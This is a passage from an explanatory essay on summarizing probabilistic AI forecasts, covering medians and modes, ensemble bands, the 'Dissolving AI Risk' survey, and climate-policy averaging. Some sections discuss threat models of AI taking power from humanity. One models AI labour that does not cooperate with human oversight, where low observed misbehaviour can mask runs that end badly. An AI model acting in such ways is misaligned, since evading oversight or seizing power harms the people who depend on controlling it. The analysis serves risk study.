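Checking the same forecast year after year adds less information than it seems to. In the combined toy model, errors at years four and eight have a correlation of 0.87, because a wrong growth rate affects both. A forecaster whose predictions are too low ten years in a row may have made only one mistake. Repeated one-year forecasts are a better test, provided she updates each time. If her model is right, the errors will be independent, so a run of errors in the same direction suggests that she adjusts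 too slowly or that the growth rate is changing. Roodman's model of economic history failed this kind of test.

Farmer and Lafond could test their formula on 53 technologies, but a forecast of AI progress can be tested against only one history. Forecasting many benchmarks gives more outcomes to score, though a single cause, such as the growth of reinforcement learning, may move most of them together. Scores can still show fairly soon that a forecaster is bad at predicting next year's benchmarks. It takes much longer to judge whether her 10% chance of a decade-long stall was reasonable, because the absence of a stall is almost as likely if the true chance was 10% as if it was 1%.

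The November forecasts will be easier to score if the forecasters also publish probabilities for things that outsiders can measure within months, such as the pace of progress in mid-2027. The main prediction may never get a fair test, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and the forecasters are calling for one. If companies do slow down, an uneventful 2027 would not prove the forecasters wrong.

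## What a distribution of outcomes shows and what it hides

Most readers of a forecast see one date and perhaps a shaded band, not the individual runs. Summarizing the same runs differently can move that date by years.

### Mode, median and mean

The mode of a set of arrival dates is the most likely date, and the mean is the average. In a bell curve, both are the same as the median. Forecasts of AI milestones are usually right-skewed, with a longer tail on the late side, because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today. The tail makes the mean later than the median, while the mode is usually earlier than the median.

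Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 gives the time until AGI a lognormal distribution with a median of 3.2 years, and the logarithm of that time has a standard deviation *σ* of 0.7. The mode of a lognormal is the median times e^(−*σ*²), and the mean is the median times e^(*σ*²/2).

| Summary | Waiting time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.0 years | spring 2027 |
| Median | 3.2 years | mid-2028 |
| Mean | 4.1 years | spring 2029 |

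The most likely calendar year for AGI to arrive is 2027, but the probability is only 22%, compared with 17% for 2026 and 18% for 2028. The probability that it arrives by the end of 2027 is 41%.

Readers of *AI 2027* disagreed about what the year in its title meant. When the team started writing, 2027 was one author's median forecast for the arrival of AGI. Further modelling and new evidence pushed his median to 2028, which left 2027 as his mode. The team explained this in a footnote but didn't delay the story's events by a year, since a rewrite would have taken a long time and hardly changed the implications.

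Many readers still thought 2027 was the team's central forecast, or that the published models had generated the story. One critic reported that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear otherwise. The author replied that the team had developed the story and the models in parallel, and would have rewritten the story if it had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible. A story has to happen in some year, so the mode is a reasonable choice, but it is a poor date to plan around because in the example above there is a 59% chance that AGI comes after 2027.

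Unlike the median, the mode also depends on the scale and on how the forecaster groups dates. If the forecaster plots the logarithm of the waiting time, the peak moves to 3.2 years, because the logarithm follows a symmetrical bell curve. In an ensemble, the peak can also shift when the forecaster groups dates by quarter instead of by year.

### Runs that never arrive

If 90% of runs reach a milestone after an average of ten years and the other 10% level off and never reach it, the mean waiting time is infinite. A modeller who drops the stalled runs gets a mean of ten years. If she instead counts them as reaching the milestone when the simulation ends, the mean depends on the simulation's length. It is 16.5 years for a 75-year simulation and 109 years for a 1,000-year one.

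The median is less sensitive to runs that never reach the milestone. If a share *q* of runs never reach it, the overall median is the date by which a fraction 0.5/(1 − *q*) of the remaining runs have reached it. With *q* at 10%, that is the 56th percentile of the remaining runs. If more than half of all runs never reach the milestone, there is no median date, and the forecaster can only give the chance of reaching it by each year.

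A 2026 ensemble from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, models the share of AI labour that doesn't cooperate with human oversight. The group calls a run high-risk if that share exceeds 10%. The model tracks progress by the ratio of AI labour to human labour instead of calendar time. Among runs that end above 20%, the median run crosses the 20% line when the ratio is about 10. That median excludes the 12% of high-risk runs that never cross the line. Including them would move the median to the 57th percentile of the runs that cross, which lies somewhere between ratios of 10 and 200.

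Davidson's median takeoff time of 2.9 years has a similar limit, since it covers only the runs that reached full automation by 2100, which were 89% of the total. Both figures are fine as long as readers know which runs they leave out.

### The median run and the run with median inputs

A median-parameter run sets every input to its median. Its result can differ from the median of all runs whenever a milestone needs several things at once. Suppose AGI requires both enough chips and a new training method, and each will be ready, independently, at an uncertain date with a median of 2030 and a standard deviation of three years. The median-parameter run reaches AGI in 2030. Half of all runs have both only by the middle of 2031, when each requirement has a 71% chance of being ready (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5). With five such requirements, the median moves to 2033. If any one of five routes would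 be enough, the median is 2026.

Tadepalli's capability ratio drops from 3.45 at his central values to a median of 2.01 across draws, mostly because his central values aren't medians. Setting every input to its median gives a ratio of about 1.9, close to the median across draws.

The lower of Tadepalli's two ratios is a better example, because an explosion needs both to be above 1. The lower ratio is 1.07 in the median-parameter run, which means an explosion, but its median across draws is 0.99. The median is lower because, although half of the draws have an efficiency ratio above 1.07, the capability ratio is below 1.07 in some of those. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07 with data this uncertain. Still, someone who published only the single run would have reported an explosion, while slightly more than half of the draws had none.

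The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median gap between the events. Suppose that in three runs AI automates coding in 2028, 2030 and 2035, and superintelligence follows in 2029, 2040 and 2036 respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, six years apart. But the gaps within the runs are one year, ten years and one year, so the median gap is one year. Estimating how fast a takeoff would be therefore requires the gap from each run.

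### Bands and the runs behind them

In the draw-once toy model, the same run stays at the 90th percentile throughout, so the upper edge of a band that holds the middle 80% of runs is itself a run. In the yearly-shock model, runs cross. Only about a third of the runs above the 90th percentile after one year are above it after four, so the upper edge joins different runs at different dates. The band contains 80% of runs on any one date, but fewer than 80% stay inside it the whole time.

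A shaded band can hide the fact that the runs fall into two clusters. Suppose that after ten years half of the runs have levelled off near 4 doublings and the other half have taken off and are near 20. The band covers everything in between, and the mean is 12, where there are no runs. The median would jump from near 4 to near 20 if the share of runs that level off fell from 51% to 49%. A histogram of the levels in year ten would show both clusters.

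A distribution of outcomes can also hide sudden jumps. Suppose capability stays flat until a breakthrough adds 10 doublings at once, and each year has a 20% chance of bringing that breakthrough. The average across runs is 2 doublings after one year, 3.6 after two and 4.9 after three. This average rises smoothly and gradually levels off, while each individual run is flat with at most one jump. The 80% band stretches from 0 to 10 for the first ten years, which is accurate but doesn't show that the change is instantaneous. To show that, the modeller can line the runs up by the date of their breakthrough instead of by calendar year.

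EleutherAI plotted a median line and bands containing 85% of the runs. By comparing individual runs, it also found that every sampled run that ends well has a counterpart that looks almost the same but ends badly. The rate of misbehaviour that developers observe never differs by more than two percentage points within a pair. The bands can't show this similarity, which means that a low rate of observed misbehaviour can't prove that a run will end well.

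Observed misbehaviour helps predict whether a run ends well. Overall, 35% of the runs do. Among runs where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of the others. These three percentages imply that only about a fifth of the runs are in the first group. When AI labour is five times human labour, the same comparison shows a wider gap, with 79% ending well in the first group and 22% in the second.

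All these paths are smooth because the model holds its parameters constant within a run. EleutherAI points out that a sudden change in a parameter would produce an abrupt failure. Because the model assumes smoothness, the ensemble isn't evidence for it.

### Is a share of draws a probability?

Tadepalli denies that his 49% is the probability of an explosion, partly because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. He also thinks the data can't support a precise probability, even for someone who takes the model literally, because they are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

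The opposing view is that the 49% is the modeller's probability of an explosion, given the model, as long as each distribution represents what she really believes about that input. Rejecting that figure would then be like calling a die fair but refusing to put the chance of a six at one in six. Once the six inputs have values, the model either produces an explosion or doesn't, so the share of draws that produce one can only be a degree of belief, not the frequency with which explosions happen.

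This argument depends heavily on the distributions. Tadepalli's best estimate of the substitution parameter *σ* is 0.61, yet only 27% of his draws are above that, and only 28% are above his central value for the task-length index. If the distributions described his beliefs, closer to half of the draws would probably be above his best estimates. This can't change the result much, because higher values of both parameters would help only with the capability condition. The efficiency condition holds in just 56% of draws, so the share that meets both conditions can't exceed that. The distribution for efficiency growth matters far more, and it pools four estimates that differ by an order of magnitude.

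The modeller must also mean what her correlations imply, including the ones she set to zero. And she needs to allow for the model being wrong. If *w* is her confidence in the model and *p* is the chance she would give an explosion if the model is wrong, then

probability of an explosion = *w* × 49% + (1 − *w*) × *p*

With *w* at 60%, the answer is 33% if *p* is 10% and 65% if *p* is 90%, and she can't find out what *p* is by running more draws.

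Tadepalli denies that his 49% is the probability of an explosion, but he still calls an explosion plausible, and a reader who has to make a decision will turn "plausible" into a number, most likely with 49% in mind. He prefers his finding that efficiency is the lower ratio in 80% of draws, because it doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1. But that finding is also a share of draws and depends on the same distributions. A modeller who wants to avoid probabilities altogether can make only conditional statements, such as that an explosion requires efficiency to grow faster than research input.

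The denial seems right for this model, because its author didn't choose the distributions to express beliefs. A forecaster who does choose them that way, as the AI Futures Project tries to, can't make the same denial. The share of her runs that produce an outcome is her probability of that outcome given the model, and she should either endorse that figure or publish an adjusted one that she does endorse.

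### Two coins

Even an honestly reported probability can hide whether the uncertainty comes from process noise or from an unknown parameter, which can matter for a decision. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip, and so does a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 99% or 1%. The uncertainty about the fair coin is all process noise, while nearly all the uncertainty about the other coin is about a parameter, its chance of heads.

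| Outcome | Fair coin | Coin with unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 50% | 50% |
| Two heads in two tosses | 25% | 49% |
| At least one head in two tosses | 75% | 51% |
| Ten heads in ten tosses | 0.1% | 45% |
| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 50% | 98% |

The two coins are equivalent for someone who bets on a single toss. The difference matters if there are several tosses, or if the bettor can watch one toss first. Someone who watches one toss can then bet a dollar at even odds that the next will land on the same side. The average gain from this bet is zero with the fair coin and 96 cents with the other.

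Suppose a regulator oversees five AI projects and gives each a 10% chance of a serious accident. If the accidents depend on independent random events, the chance of at least one is 41% and the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. If they instead depend on a single unknown, such as whether a safety method that all five projects use works, both chances are 10%. The expected number of accidents is 0.5 in either case. A fund that can pay for one accident would be nearly adequate in the first case, because the chance of two or more is only 8%. In the second case, all five accidents would happen together and the fund would leave four unpaid, so the regulator would do better to spend the money on testing the method.

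The source of the spread therefore matters when people face the same risk repeatedly, when several projects share it, or when people can learn something before committing, but not for a single bet with no chance to learn.

### The dispute over "dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Froolow, a health economist, tried to draw practical advice from a distribution of risks. The essay entered a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted to know whether its own estimates of AI risk were wrong. It uses a six-step argument from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. The argument starts with strong incentives to build advanced AI systems and ends with an AI permanently taking power from humanity, a catastrophe that occurs only if all six steps happen.

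Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked for a probability at each step. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. Then came the simulation, which follows a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe:

1. For each step, pick one respondent's answer at random.
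2. Multiply the six answers to get one possible level of risk.
3. Repeat 5,000 times.

The risk is below 3% in about half of the draws and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The distribution is lopsided because each draw multiplies its answers together, so the risk is high only if the answer at every step is high. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a risk of 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

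Froolow concluded that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the headline figure. That figure is a geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by multiplying the odds from all *n* draws, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back into a probability. The survey averages behind the 18.7% are also geometric means of odds. One critic replied that the simple average of the results was 9.65%. The choice of average mattered for the contest because the Future Fund counted an estimate below 7% as a major change of view.

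The critic is right about betting odds. Suppose the true chance of winning a gamble is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the gamble pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The simple average of the two chances is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9% and an expected loss of $11. Someone who took many such gambles would win a quarter of them and gain an average of $5 per gamble.

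If the draws represent possible worlds, Froolow's own distribution implies a total chance of catastrophe above the lower figure of 1.6%. The 5% of draws with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the numbers are different people's forecasts of the same event, and some forecasters use it by default for such forecasts. Froolow leaned mildly towards it on those grounds. But a single draw can combine the answers of six different people, so it is neither one person's forecast nor a known state of the world. Mixing answers this way also removes any correlation between a person's answers. If people who find one step unlikely tend to find the others unlikely too, independent draws will produce too few extreme results. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* Froolow concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle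 to correlated parameters".

Froolow cared more about getting people to look past averages than about which average they used, and compared AI risk to a house that may have bad wiring. If a careless electrician did the work, the chance of a fire is 50% a year; otherwise it is 1%. A premium insurance policy designed for a 10% risk suits neither case, so the owner should first find out who did the wiring. Likewise, funders should spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, and prepare a separate plan for each case. The survey suggested that the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

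That advice is good only if the distribution splits the risk by facts that research can uncover and the funder can't change. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. All three descriptions can fit the same process. Safety work does the most good under the last description if it can change which of the two situations comes about, even though it looks nearly hopeless there because the outcome seems settled either way. A survey of opinions can't show whether the situation is already settled. If three quarters of respondents think a step is almost certain and a quarter think it almost impossible, they might disagree about a fixed fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, or about something that policy could still influence, such as who will be able to build it.

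The skew towards low risks also comes partly from the model's structure, which requires all six steps for a catastrophe. If there were instead six separate routes to catastrophe, any of which would be enough, one high probability would make the total risk high, and the draws would skew towards high risks. Froolow checked a version with four steps and the headline average hardly changed, but every version still required all of its steps. The essay is convincing that uncertainty about a few steps can make their product very uncertain, but much less convincing that the risk from AI is probably below 3%.

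### The average of the best plans

A forecaster who wants to recommend a policy instead of estimate a probability might find the best policy for each run and average the results. Climate economists did this for years, and Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, tested how well it works using DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, with uncertainty about the damage that warming will do. They compared the averaged policy with the best policy for a decision-maker who takes all possible futures into account in every period. The averaged policy had the wrong size and could even err in direction, calling for a stronger response to uncertainty where the correct policy was weaker, or the reverse. It could also be inconsistent, stricter when measured by the share of emissions cut and laxer when measured by spending on cuts.

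Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain that the error arises because the modeller doesn't know the parameter's value, but the simulated policymaker in each run does and picks the best policy for it. Averaging these policies shows what people would do on average if they knew the value, which can be very different from what they should do when they don't know it.

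Suppose an agency will need 100 trained inspectors when a certain AI milestone arrives, and thinks the milestone is equally likely to come in two years or in ten. If it comes in two, the best plan is to hire all 100 now, and if in ten, to hire none yet. The average of the two plans is to hire 50. Suppose also that society loses 10 units for each missing inspector and 1 for each idle one.

| Inspectors hired now | Cost if early | Cost if late | Expected cost |
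|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 50 | 500 | 50 | 275 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Hiring 100 is best, and the averaged plan costs more than five times as much. The correct way to use the simulation is to test each plan on all the runs and choose the one with the lowest expected cost. An even better plan may leave some decisions for later, such as hiring part of the staff now and the rest if progress speeds up. Lemoine and Rudik prefer such adaptive policies, though these are much harder to compute.

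The simple method is still useful for showing which assumptions a policy is sensitive to and for estimating how much information is worth. If the agency could learn the date before hiring, it would have no costs, so it should be willing to pay up to 50 units to learn it.

Averaged policies aren't always far off. Crost and Traeger (2010), in an earlier working paper titled *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, compared parameters drawn once before each run with uncertainty that returns every year. The averaged path could never occur in reality, because for part of the century it combined higher temperatures with lower damage than a feasible path. Yet its carbon tax was surprisingly close to the median tax across runs with yearly uncertainty. The error from averaging depends on the problem, and nobody can tell how large it is without solving the version with recurring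 uncertainty at least once.

The source of the uncertainty can also change the best policy. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, modelled both random variation in temperature and uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The random variation led the decision-maker to save more as a precaution, while uncertainty about the climate's response raised the best present-day carbon tax by about 25%. A planner who saw only the combined spread of temperatures couldn't have known which response was appropriate.

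### What a forecast should publish

The most useful thing a modeller can release is a file with one row per run, listing the sampled inputs and the date of every milestone. Readers could then work out the mode, the median gap between two milestones, or the cost of their own plans without relying on someone else's choice of summary. On a chart, 20 or 30 runs picked at random and drawn over the band would show whether the paths are smooth, cross each other or form clusters. Choosing the runs by hand risks favouring dramatic ones, which are usually not typical.

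The modeller should say where each input distribution came from and whether it represents a belief or just spans the published estimates. They should also list the correlations between inputs, including those set to zero, and report how far the 10th and 90th percentiles move under another plausible set of correlations. Finally, they should report runs that never reach the forecast milestone separately, and distinguish those still progressing when the simulation ended from those that had stalled for good, because the difference matters a lot for long-term planning.

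A forecast should give its results with process noise on and with it off. In the combined toy model, the chance of being at 16 or more doublings at the end of year four is about 2% if only the growth rate is uncertain, about 2% if there are only yearly shocks, and 8% with both. A forecaster who left out either one would underestimate the chance of an early surprise by a factor of three or four, even though the median would stay at 12 doublings. Developers of models without noise, which include most of the well-known ones, could add a simple yearly shock of a plausible size and report how much the early and late percentiles change.
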